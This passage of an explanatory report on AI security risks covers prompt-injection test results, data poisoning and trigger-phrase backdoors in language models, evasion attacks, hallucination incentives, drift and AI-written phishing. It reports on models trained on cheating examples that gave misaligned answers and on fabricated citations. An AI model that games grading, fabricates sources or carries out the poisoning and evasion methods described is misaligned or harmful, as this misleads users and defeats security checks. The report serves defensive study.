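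Opus 5's later results make that look premature. Attackers given 15 attempts on Gray Swan's fixed test succeeded 2.0% of the time at launch and 4.8% in September, probably because the newer version of the test added 670 attacks. In a new browser test, attackers broke seven of 110 scenarios with the filters off and none with them on. Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test in February, but Gray Swan's stronger attacker later succeeded against the newer Opus 5 in all 40 coding scenarios. An attack success rate of zero seems to depend at least as much on the attacks in the test as on the model.

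The NCSC article therefore seems right that companies shouldn't expect a guarantee from the model. Lower rates of successful attack still matter where a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse, such as a wrongly sorted CV that a recruiter will read anyway. They are much less reassuring for an agent that reads suppliers' emails and can pay invoices without approval, because an attacker can keep sending emails and needs only one to work. David C suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

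## Data poisoning and evasion

An attacker can also cause an AI system to make mistakes without giving it any instructions. For example, a spammer could add misleading examples to a spam filter's training data (data poisoning) or reword a message so that the trained filter lets it through (evasion). Deloitte classifies both as capability risks, along with prompt injection.

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's guide to attacks of this kind, treat predictive AI, such as a fraud detector, separately from generative AI. Within each type they sort attacks by four properties:

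- the stage of learning, meaning whether the attack comes during training or once the model is in use
- the attacker's goal, which may be to make the system useless, to get particular wrong results, to extract private information or, with generative AI, to get around limits on misuse
- the attacker's access, for example to the training data, to documents the system retrieves, or only to the box where users type their questions
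- the attacker's knowledge, from everything about the model (a "white-box" attack) to almost nothing (a "black-box" attack)

Poisoning happens during training and evasion happens once the model is in use, which affects who can address each. Whoever collects the training data is best placed to prevent poisoning, while evasion is a problem for whoever runs the finished system. Evasion usually spoils one decision at a time, but a poisoned model stays faulty until someone retrains or replaces it.

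### Ways to poison a system

Some attackers want to make a model worse at everything. In an early example, Nelson and colleagues attacked a spam filter by sending it spam containing long runs of words from ordinary business email. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and began blocking genuine messages. This kind of poisoning is fairly easy to notice because the model's overall accuracy drops.

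Targeted poisoning changes a model's results for only a few cases. An attacker might get a detector to treat one family of malware as harmless while still catching other malware. Overall accuracy hardly changes, so routine monitoring probably won't reveal the problem. The attacker doesn't always need to control the labels, which are the correct answers attached to the training examples, because slightly altered examples with correct labels can be enough.

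A backdoor is a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. In 2017, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training pictures and changed those pictures' labels. The classifier learned to give the false label to any picture with the patch. Wenger and colleagues later did the same to face recognition, using sunglasses and earrings as triggers. A backdoored model works normally when the trigger is absent, so tests that don't include the trigger won't reveal the backdoor.

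An attacker can also tamper with the documents a system retrieves. If someone changes the refund limit on a retailer's help page from £50 to £500, the customer service assistant will quote the wrong limit even though the model is unchanged. Deloitte defines data poisoning as altering a model's training dataset but adds that retrieval systems increase the risk, so it seems to count this case too. Vassilev and colleagues classify this case separately, as control over resources that the model reads while in use. (If the planted text contains instructions, the attack is indirect prompt injection.) Their distinction is useful because the two problems are repaired differently. The retailer can correct a web page in minutes and restrict who may edit it, but it may be unable to retrain a model it bought.

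### Recorded cases

Poisoning is hard to carry out because the attacker needs some control over training. Vassilev and colleagues describe three real cases. In 2016, Microsoft took down Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, less than 24 hours after users began to corrupt it. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to mislead its spam filter. Someone also submitted many near-copies of a piece of ransomware to VirusTotal, which classifies suspicious files, to make the service misclassify that ransomware family.

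All three systems kept learning from material that strangers could send them. A bank that retrains its fraud detector weekly on customers' reports is in a similar position, and is more exposed to poisoning than one that retrains yearly on cases its own staff have checked.

Developers train large language models on text from the public web, where attackers can also publish. Some publishers distribute a training dataset as a list of web addresses rather than as text. An attacker can buy expired domains on the list and put new content there for developers to download.

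### How many documents it takes

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. This made large models look safe, because 0.1% of a 260-billion-token training set is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the values that training sets).

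The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion.

The researchers chose gibberish, which is a nuisance at worst, because they could measure it without training the models any further. The result doesn't show that 250 web pages could make a model leak customer records. They did implant a harmful behaviour during fine-tuning, a later stage in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters learned to answer dangerous requests when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even when the researchers raised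 the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

It is less clear whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would last. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the safety training that developers give a model before release, and they note that earlier studies disagree. More complicated behaviour might also require more poisoned documents.

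### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clean data may barely dilute poison, and Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a case where it also does harm. They told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German words. Earlier research had shown that a copy of a model can pick up habits from such data, even when the data seem unrelated to the habit.

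A fresh copy trained only on these 5,000 lists never answered in German. The researchers then mixed in 100,000 ordinary lists, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned someone else. A copy trained just as long on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German, so the longer training doesn't explain the difference.

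Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model can't tell whether the name Michael or the number task goes with German, because the two always appear together in the poisoned data. In their explanation, training tends to link German to the task, which is more prominent, so the link has no effect in ordinary conversation. In the clean lists, the same task appears without German, which leaves the name as the only explanation.

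They express this in a simple formula for L, the fraction of the habit that the copy shows when the trigger appears in ordinary conversation:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the habit to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% with no clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. The researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the fact that 76% is close to the measured 72% isn't evidence for the formula. The formula also doesn't explain why a second small model, Gemma, learned German from the poisoned lists alone once there were at least 50,000 of them.

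In another experiment, the poisoned examples showed an assistant cheating on small tasks under a prompt that told it to care only about passing the grading. After training on these examples alone, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions under that prompt were misaligned, meaning that they expressed harmful aims or gave harmful advice. When four fifths of the training examples were clean, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under a normal prompt, the rate stayed about where it had been before training. The evidence so far comes from fine-tuning two small language models and a small image classifier on poisoned data that the researchers made themselves.

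### Screening training data

The first of these findings means that spot checks are nearly useless against a careful attacker. If documents average 1,000 tokens, a set of 260 billion tokens contains about 260 million documents. A reviewer who reads 10,000 at random has about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. An attacker who expects an automatic filter to remove 95% of the poison can plant 5,000 documents and still get 250 through. Pages of random tokens should be easy to filter out, so a real attacker would need something less conspicuous.

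A developer might train a small test model on each supplier's batch of data and reject any batch that causes bad behaviour. The 5,000 number lists in the German experiment would pass that test, and they would also pass a human reading because each list looks ordinary. The developer therefore has to test a model trained on the full mixture, and even then the backdoor shows only if a tester happens to type the trigger. Clarke and colleagues propose removing anything that identifies the source of an example, such as a template or a tag, before mixing data from several sources. This would remove some possible triggers, but they have not tested it.

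Most of the other defences that Vassilev and colleagues review have similar gaps. Software that looks for unusual training examples works less well when the attacker controls only a small share of the data. Tools that inspect a finished model for triggers mostly suit image classifiers whose trigger is a fixed visual pattern. Publishers can release a digital fingerprint of each file so that developers can detect later changes. Fingerprints reveal content that was replaced after a web address lapsed, but not pages that were malicious from the start.

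A company deals with a compromised model mainly through its supplier, but it controls its own fine-tuning examples, the feedback its systems learn from and the documents they retrieve. It can record who added what, and limit what the model may do without approval in case it has a backdoor anyway.

### Evasion as a mathematical problem

Evasion starts from an input that the model classifies correctly. Let x be that input, written as a list of numbers, and let f(x) be the model's score for it. The attacker looks for a change δ, of size at most ε, such that f(x + δ) leads to a different decision. The limit ε is meant to keep the change from being noticed or from making the input unfit for its purpose.

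A simple email filter shows why a tiny change can be enough to evade detection. Suppose the filter measures 1,000 features of a message, multiplies each by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and adds the results to get a score. It blocks any message that scores above zero. The attacker's message scores +0.8, and the attacker may change each feature by at most ε = 0.01.

The best attack lowers every feature with a positive weight by 0.01 and raises every feature with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change reduces the score by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so the 1,000 changes together reduce it by 1.0. The score falls from +0.8 to −0.2, and the filter lets the message through.

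Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.03. A company that tests its filter with random noise could therefore conclude that the filter is very stable. The number of features also matters, because the same attack on a filter with ten features would move the score by just 0.01. An image has many thousands of features, because every pixel has three colour values.

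For small changes to an input, modern models often behave roughly like simple sums of its features. An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate how the score responds to each feature, change all the features slightly in the harmful direction, and repeat. An attacker without a copy can send the model slightly different inputs and observe how its answers change. Recent methods usually need fewer than 1,000 queries. Hiding the model's confidence scores slows the search but doesn't prevent it, because some methods need only the final decision. The attacker can also develop the attack on a substitute model, since a change that fools one model often fools another.

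### Evasion outside the laboratory

Researchers have used stickers to make a vision system misread road signs and have fooled face recognition with printed spectacle frames. Criminals seem to use simpler methods. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me detected more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks, some by people wearing masks or holding up videos of someone else. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a man in New Jersey who, according to prosecutors, used wigs to get past the same service as part of a $2.5 million benefits fraud.

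Researchers looked at 4,600 pages that a commercial detector of phishing websites had marked as uncertain, and found 100 that somebody had altered to evade it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, such as the logos that a detector might look for, without solving any optimisation problem. A person can easily see these changes, so they don't stay within a small perturbation limit ε, and a defence against invisible changes might not stop them. Sending uncertain cases to a human analyst, as this detector's operators did, at least gives someone a chance to notice.

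### Adversarial training

The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model while they train it. They take a batch of examples, work out the most damaging small change to each one, attach the correct label to the changed versions, and adjust the model so that it gets them right. Then they repeat the process with new changes, because the old ones no longer work as well. *Auto-ART* (2026), a paper on testing robustness, credits Madry and colleagues with the standard formulation:

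minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

In this formula, θ is the model's parameters, y is the correct label and L is the penalty for a wrong answer (not the fraction L in the earlier formula). The maximum inside the brackets represents the attacker, and the minimum outside represents the developer.

Deloitte describes adversarial training as a way to replicate cyberattacks and find security gaps. That sounds more like a penetration test, in which hired testers look for weaknesses and report them. Adversarial training changes the model itself, so a company that wants it should check that a supplier is offering it.

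Adversarial training takes roughly eleven times as much computing as ordinary training if developers take ten steps to find each damaging change. It also makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured this loss of accuracy for 186 adversarially trained models on standard image collections, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet, which has larger pictures in 1,000 classes. In the tests below, the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255, or 4 levels for ImageNet.

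| Image collection | Most robust model, ordinary images | Most robust model, under attack | Best ordinary model, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The best ordinary models often have a more advanced design, which accounts for part of the accuracy gap between them and the robust models. On ImageNet, the robust models were on average 17.9 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model, but only 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary models of the same design.

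Whether robustness is worth the loss of accuracy depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm they do. A strong attack makes an ordinary model get nearly every attacked image wrong. Assuming it gets all of them wrong, the ImageNet figures imply that the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only if attackers have altered more than about 16% of the images. But if a mistake on an attacked image does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the robust model is the better choice once one image in 500 is an attack. An identity service might therefore have reason to accept the loss of accuracy, but a shop that sorts its own product photos has little.

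### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

Robustness to small changes in inputs remains an open problem after more than a decade of work. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call it a "toy" problem that researchers have largely failed to solve. In July 2026, Bunzel noted that the newest model on the main public ranking dated from 2024. Larger models and more training data improve robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites a study in which robustness on CIFAR-10 levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images also fooled people. A perfect score may therefore be impossible, but the best model on the ranking is still well below 90%.

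Many published defences are also weaker than they first looked. *Auto-ART* reports that Croce and Hein tested more than 50 defended models with a stronger set of attacks and found that the original results were often more than ten percentage points too high. It also reports a test of 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, in which worst-case accuracy fell below random guessing. Training against one kind of change may give little protection against another.

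Some defences offer a mathematical guarantee instead of a test score. In randomised smoothing, the system classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. This makes it possible to prove that no change to the input below a certain size would alter the answer. The guarantee usually covers only some inputs, and the noise lowers accuracy.

### Whether generative AI is more exposed

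Deloitte states that generative systems are often vulnerable to evasion "at a greater scale than traditional AI" because anyone who can query a model can learn about its labels and confidence scores and use them to steer its decisions. But this describes a black-box attack on an ordinary classifier, which researchers were already carrying out on older AI, and many chatbots return text without confidence scores. Deloitte's example, getting past an intrusion detection system, also usually involves predictive AI.

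The claim is hard to test because evasion has no clear meaning for a chatbot. An image classifier should still label an altered picture of a cat as a cat, so researchers can limit the size of the change and count the errors. But an attacker who wants harmful text from a language model can type anything. Rando and colleagues argue that the lack of such a limit makes attacks on language models harder to define, defend against and measure. Vassilev and colleagues have no class called evasion in their scheme for generative AI, and use direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection instead. Deloitte's *Cybersecurity meets AI and GenAI* (2024) made a similar distinction a year earlier by listing adversarial examples and input injection as separate threats.

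Evasion could be defined more broadly to include prompt injection. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) treats both prompt injection and attacks on image classifiers as manipulation of a model's input, though it considers them fundamentally different. Even under this broader definition, the published success rates don't support Deloitte's claim. Attacks reduce the accuracy of the most robust CIFAR-10 model from 93.6% to 75.3%, and an undefended classifier does far worse. By contrast, even 15 attempts from Gray Swan's fixed set of prompt injections rarely succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1. The comparison is very rough, because the attacks on the image model were tailored to it with full knowledge of its workings.

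Attacks on language models are also improving. Rando and colleagues observed in 2025 that people still found better attacks than software did, which limited how quickly anyone could produce them. OpenAI's automated attacker has since beaten human testers by a wide margin. Making models larger doesn't seem to be enough to solve the problem. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* cites research in which larger language models were not consistently more robust. Models that accept images also have the older weakness, because an attacker can make small changes to an image that an agent looks at.

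Deloitte's statement is more convincing if "scale" refers to reach and consequences. Far more people can type a sentence than can calculate how to alter an image to fool a classifier, and many companies build on the same few models, so one successful prompt may work in many places. Tricking an agent can also have worse consequences than making a classifier give a wrong label, because the agent may send an email or move money. None of this shows that an attack on a generative system is more likely to succeed. A company that runs a fraud or malware detector alongside its chatbot should test both, because the evidence of evasion by real criminals comes mostly from classifiers like these detectors.

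## Hallucination and other failures without an attacker

Hallucination is the only one of Deloitte's four capability risks that needs no attacker. A chatbot can invent a policy clause even though nobody has tampered with its training data, its documents or its prompt. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, puts such errors in a class called "unreliable outputs", which arise without outside manipulation. Drift, in which a system gets worse as the conditions around it change, is another malfunction of this kind. It fits Deloitte's definition of capability risk but has no heading of its own. (Neither do agents that take harmful actions on their own.)

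### Attacks and malfunctions

Security staff prepare for attacks by threat modelling, which means asking who might attack a system, what the attacker wants and which parts the attacker can reach. This is little help with malfunctions, because nobody is choosing inputs to cause one. The company needs to know how often the system goes wrong in ordinary use, and can estimate this by testing it on a random sample of real questions. If the system answers 300 in a row correctly, the company can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, since a system with a 1% error rate would do this only about 5% of the time.

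That calculation holds only if future questions resemble the sample. An attacker searches for the rare inputs that make the system fail, so a good result in quality testing is weak evidence of security. Conversely, a system that resists every prompt injection can still misquote the refund policy to an honest customer.

For the whole category, Deloitte mostly recommends security controls, such as an "AI firewall" that monitors what enters and leaves the model. The firewall might stop a customer's record from leaking, but it may miss an invented refund rule because the rule looks like ordinary output. Deloitte's advice to have people judge the output is more relevant to hallucination. Responsibility for hallucination should therefore probably fall to whoever manages the quality of the service, rather than to the security chiefs for whom Deloitte wrote the scheme.

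### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known explanation of hallucination. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. The team asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Their argument has two parts. The first concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues prove that even error-free training text would leave a model that makes errors. They do this by comparing writing with an easier task, which is to judge whether a given response is valid. Any language model can do the easier task if one treats the responses it considers likely as valid and the rest as errors. Mistakes in judging then imply mistakes in writing:

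error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid responses and |E| the number of plausible errors. Their ratio is small for a birthday, which has 364 wrong answers and only one right one (besides "I don't know"). δ measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and pretraining tends to make it small.

A model can learn to judge spelling because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so the model needs to have seen each one in training, preferably often. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because the share of facts seen once is a standard estimate, due to Alan Turing, of how much is missing from the data. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since capitals appear many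 times.

In the second part, Kalai and colleagues explain why later training doesn't remove the problem. Developers compare versions of a model by their benchmark scores, and most benchmarks treat "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine gave no credit for that response. A model that guesses when uncertain will outscore one with the same knowledge that answers "I don't know", much as a student gains by answering every question on a multiple-choice exam.

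### Making wrong answers cost something

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model what a mistake costs. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold that the question states. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. At 60% confidence, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 80% confidence, it is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so the model should answer. Under ordinary scoring, t is 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a positive expected score.

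A company can use the same calculation to set its own threshold. If a wrong answer about insurance cover does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the chatbot should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right, and otherwise pass the customer to a person.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*. They gave four leading models 4,326 factual questions and also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. With Gemini 3 Pro, the safeguard cut right answers from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%. Most businesses would presumably give up ten right answers in every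 hundred questions to avoid about nineteen wrong ones.

When the questions included the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score. The models also abstained more as the penalty rose, though not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. A company therefore can't rely on telling the model in the prompt to answer only when it is sure.

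### Objections to the argument

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that incentives can't solve hallucination because it is part of how these models work. On their view, a model continues patterns of words and has no way to detect when it lacks the facts. They report that the only thing that eliminated false answers was an outside program that checks each claim against a structured database and blocks any it can't confirm.

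In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, two small models described the same share of subjects correctly (38.8%), but one hallucinated on 30% of subjects and the other on 58.7%, mostly because the first declined more often. Models with similar knowledge can evidently differ in how much they guess. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models can estimate fairly well whether their answers are right, and a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. The proof rules out a guarantee from the model alone, but hallucination rates could still fall considerably. Where a company has a reliable database, such as its own price list, it is still a good idea to check the model's answers against it.

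Some errors also have little to do with missing knowledge. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. Models often picked the wrong scientist even when they answered separate questions about the relevant facts correctly. In a simpler example, someone wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, apparently because short distances and walking go together in their training data. A model may be quite confident when it makes this mistake, and then a penalty for guessing won't help. Kalai and colleagues allow for other causes of error, so these findings limit how much their explanation covers but don't refute it.

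The most direct test of the incentive account so far is inconclusive. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, asked open models 900 questions and checked whether the works they cited existed. The fabrication rate was 4.8% in models fresh from pretraining and 56.7% after later training. Asking for citations also raised the rate far more in the fully trained models, as one would expect if training rewards answers that look well sourced. But the rise was not steepest where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, as Naboulsi had predicted before collecting any data. The models may instead have learned to follow instructions, including instructions to supply citations they don't have. To settle the matter, researchers would have to change the reward during training and measure how fabrication changes.

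Another objection is commercial. According to Slashdot's *AI hallucinates because it's trained to fake answers it doesn't know*, the AI researcher Wei Xing told *Science* that "fixing hallucinations would kill the product", because users might leave a chatbot that keeps admitting ignorance. This is plausible for a general chatbot. In *KGHaluBench*, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions, which would annoy most people. The objection applies less to a claims department, where a colleague can look up the answer if the chatbot declines.

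### Hallucination rates in 2026

There is no single hallucination rate, because tests count different things. *AA-Omniscience*, by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at the testing firm Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and the firm keeps the results up to date. *PhantomBench* (2026) uses questions about concepts that don't exist. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam repeats easy questions to check whether a model gets them right every time (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*).

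| Test | What counts as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, version 1.1 | A wrong answer instead of an abstention, among questions the model did not get right | About 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Humanity's First Exam | Failing to get an easy question right every time | 7.6% for the best model |
| Hu and colleagues' scientist test | Choosing the scientist whom one fact rules out | 2.5% to 37.2%, depending on the model and its settings |
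| *PhantomBench* | Explaining a concept that does not exist | 33.4% across a group of small open models |
| Naboulsi's citation test | Citing a work that does not exist | 56.7% for open models after later training |

The AA-Omniscience figure measures how often a model fails to admit that it can't work out an answer, so the 4% rate doesn't mean that 4% of the model's answers are false. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had a rate of 94% in June because, when it couldn't work out an answer, it admitted this only about 6% of the time.

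Suppose model A answers 80% of questions correctly and gives wrong answers to half of the rest, so it is wrong on 10% of all questions. Model B answers 50% correctly and gives wrong answers to 4% of the rest, so it is wrong on 2%. By Kalai and colleagues' scoring, A is the better choice if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 3.75 times the credit for a right one, and B is better if the penalty is larger. This trade-off also occurs in practice, since the most accurate model on the leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 with 79%, does not have the lowest hallucination rate.

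The wording of a question also affects the error rate. The models tested in *PhantomBench* made errors 33.4% of the time when asked what a non-existent concept meant, but 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. The high rate of false citations is probably a poor guide to the newest models. A Russian news report by Губайловский, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, describes a Stanford study in which the latest models almost never invented references but flattered users more than older models did. A company should test its own system on its own questions, including some that have no answer.

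### What a false answer can cost

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one of them, lawyers submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations, which led to sanctions of more than $110,000. Part of the increase may come from wider use of AI and closer checking by opponents.

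Consulting firms have had the same problem, including the one that wrote the four-category scheme. The Taiwanese news article *AI幻覺問題真的解決了嗎* (張, 2026) reports that Deloitte's Australian firm had to refund money for a government report in which GPT-4o had invented a court judgment and academic references. KPMG took down a report on AI agents after an outside check found that only five of its 45 citations pointed correctly to their sources.

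These losses were easy to prevent, because anyone can look up a case or a paper before submitting the document. Giving the model a search tool helps but doesn't replace that check. Naboulsi cites an earlier study in which legal research tools that searched a case-law database still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Someone also has to read each case, because a lookup can confirm that it exists but not that it supports the argument.

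### Drift

A company can test a system thoroughly, leave it alone and still find a year later that it makes more mistakes. Huwyler lists five kinds of drift, which an insurer might meet as follows:

- Concept drift: fraudsters change their methods, so the old warning signs no longer indicate fraud.
- Data distribution drift: the insurer expands abroad, and the system receives types of claim it rarely saw in training.
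- Upstream data changes: another department starts recording amounts in pence instead of pounds.
- User behaviour change: customers begin to paste in whole letters instead of asking short questions.
- Feedback loop drift: the insurer retrains a fraud detector on claims that the detector itself rejected, so its mistakes become training examples.

The effect is similar when the supplier changes the model, even if the insurer's data and customers stay the same. The new version may be better on average but worse at one important task. A supplier may also route some requests to another model, as Anthropic did when its filter sent suspected hacking requests to an older version of Claude.

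The tools that check for errors can drift as well. Naboulsi used an AI judge that searched the web for each cited work. Partway through the study, its searches got worse and it began failing to confirm real works, which made the models look less honest than they were. Naboulsi noticed the problem during data collection and measured its effect by having citations judged again.

To detect a change in the model, a company can regularly run a fixed set of questions with known answers, especially before accepting a new version. Suppose a chatbot gets 20 of 500 questions wrong in March and 35 wrong in April. The company should check which answers changed. If 20 went from right to wrong and five from wrong to right, chance is an unlikely explanation, because 25 coin tosses produce 20 or more heads only about once in 500 tries. A single changed answer is much weaker evidence, because models often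 vary their wording at random even when nothing has changed. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, concerns chatbots whose answers differ from day to day.

A fixed test can't detect a change in the world, because its answer key becomes outdated too. If the insurer shortens its claims deadline, the test will keep marking the old deadline as correct. Staff therefore also need to check a fresh sample of real answers and watch for shifts in what customers ask. With a fraud detector, it may take months to learn which claims were fraudulent, so a sudden change in the share of claims it flags may be the earliest warning.

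When an AI system gives a wrong answer, the company may not know whether the cause is an attack or a malfunction. A chatbot that quotes the wrong refund limit may have invented it, or taken it from an outdated page or one that someone altered on purpose. Records of which passages the system retrieved and who last edited them are often enough to identify the cause. Without them, the company might retrain staff to check for hallucinations while an intruder keeps editing its help pages.

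## AI in the hands of attackers

Criminals can use AI against a company that has none of its own. They can call a clerk using a cloned voice, for example, so banning AI at work does nothing to prevent this kind of loss. Deloitte lists three adversarial risks: malware, phishing and impersonation. It classes attacks on AI systems as capability risks, and NIST also separates securing AI from thwarting attacks that use it. Attackers can also use AI to find flaws in software, which Deloitte mentions only as something defenders do.

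### Phishing

Most phishing sends the same generic message to thousands of people. Spear phishing, in which the attacker writes to one person about that person's work or interests, gets more clicks but used to require somebody to research each target. A language model can now do the research and the writing.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested phishing emails on 7,741 employees of a German university. Their software searched the web for each person's email address. Small language models then read the top five pages, wrote a profile, chose a plausible sender and composed an email, such as an invitation to a conference. Other employees got a generic email written by AI or by a person. A security researcher also wrote 100 personal emails by hand, with five minutes to research each target and two minutes to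 write.

| Type of email | Delivered | Share of recipients who clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by hand | 99 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |

(The paper gives 10.0% for the first row, because it divides by emails sent.)

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate. That probably overstates the effect, because the software could personalise emails only for people with public information online, while most generic emails went to people without any, who clicked less. Among the 547 people with public information who received a generic email, 32 (5.9%) clicked. On this fairer comparison, the click rate for personalised emails was about 1.8 times as high, a difference that chance would not easily explain.

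The larger change is in cost. The AI emails cost about 3 cents each, or roughly 30 cents per click. The human writer needed seven minutes per email, or about 29 minutes per click, which would cost nearly $15 at $30 an hour.

Real attackers might do better than this, because the university had warned its staff to expect a phishing exercise and the researchers used small models that run on a single graphics processor. They might also do worse, because the researchers had arranged for the spam filter to let their emails through. That may not have mattered much, since the university's filters flagged only one of 3,949 attack emails in the researchers' test. Many attacks also need the victim to type in a password after clicking.

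Hiding personal information may help less than expected. People with the most public information clicked on 6.3% of the AI's personalized emails, compared with about 12% for everyone else. The models tended to stray from the facts when they had many of them, and a few details were enough for a convincing message.

It isn't clear whether AI writes spear phishing emails as well as a skilled person does. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) found click rates of 54% for emails written by AI and for those written by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary scam emails. But the study split only 101 participants into four groups, so each rate could be off by about 20 percentage points either way.

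Hoxhunt, a company that runs phishing simulations, reported in 2025 that AI had overtaken its human testers at phishing. According to figures in Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt’s research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025), AI's success rate fell slightly, from 2.9% in March 2023 to 2.78% in March 2025, and AI came out ahead only because the human testers' rate fell further, from 4.2% to 2.25%.

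Criminals also seem to have been slow to switch to AI-written phishing. According to Expert Insights' *AI-Generated Phishing Surges As Attackers Shift Tactics, Hoxhunt Finds*, for most of 2025 AI wrote less than 5% of the phishing Hoxhunt observed, but in December it wrote 56% of reported attacks. Such a sudden jump could come from a few large campaigns or a change in how people identify AI writing, so the exact share deserves little weight.

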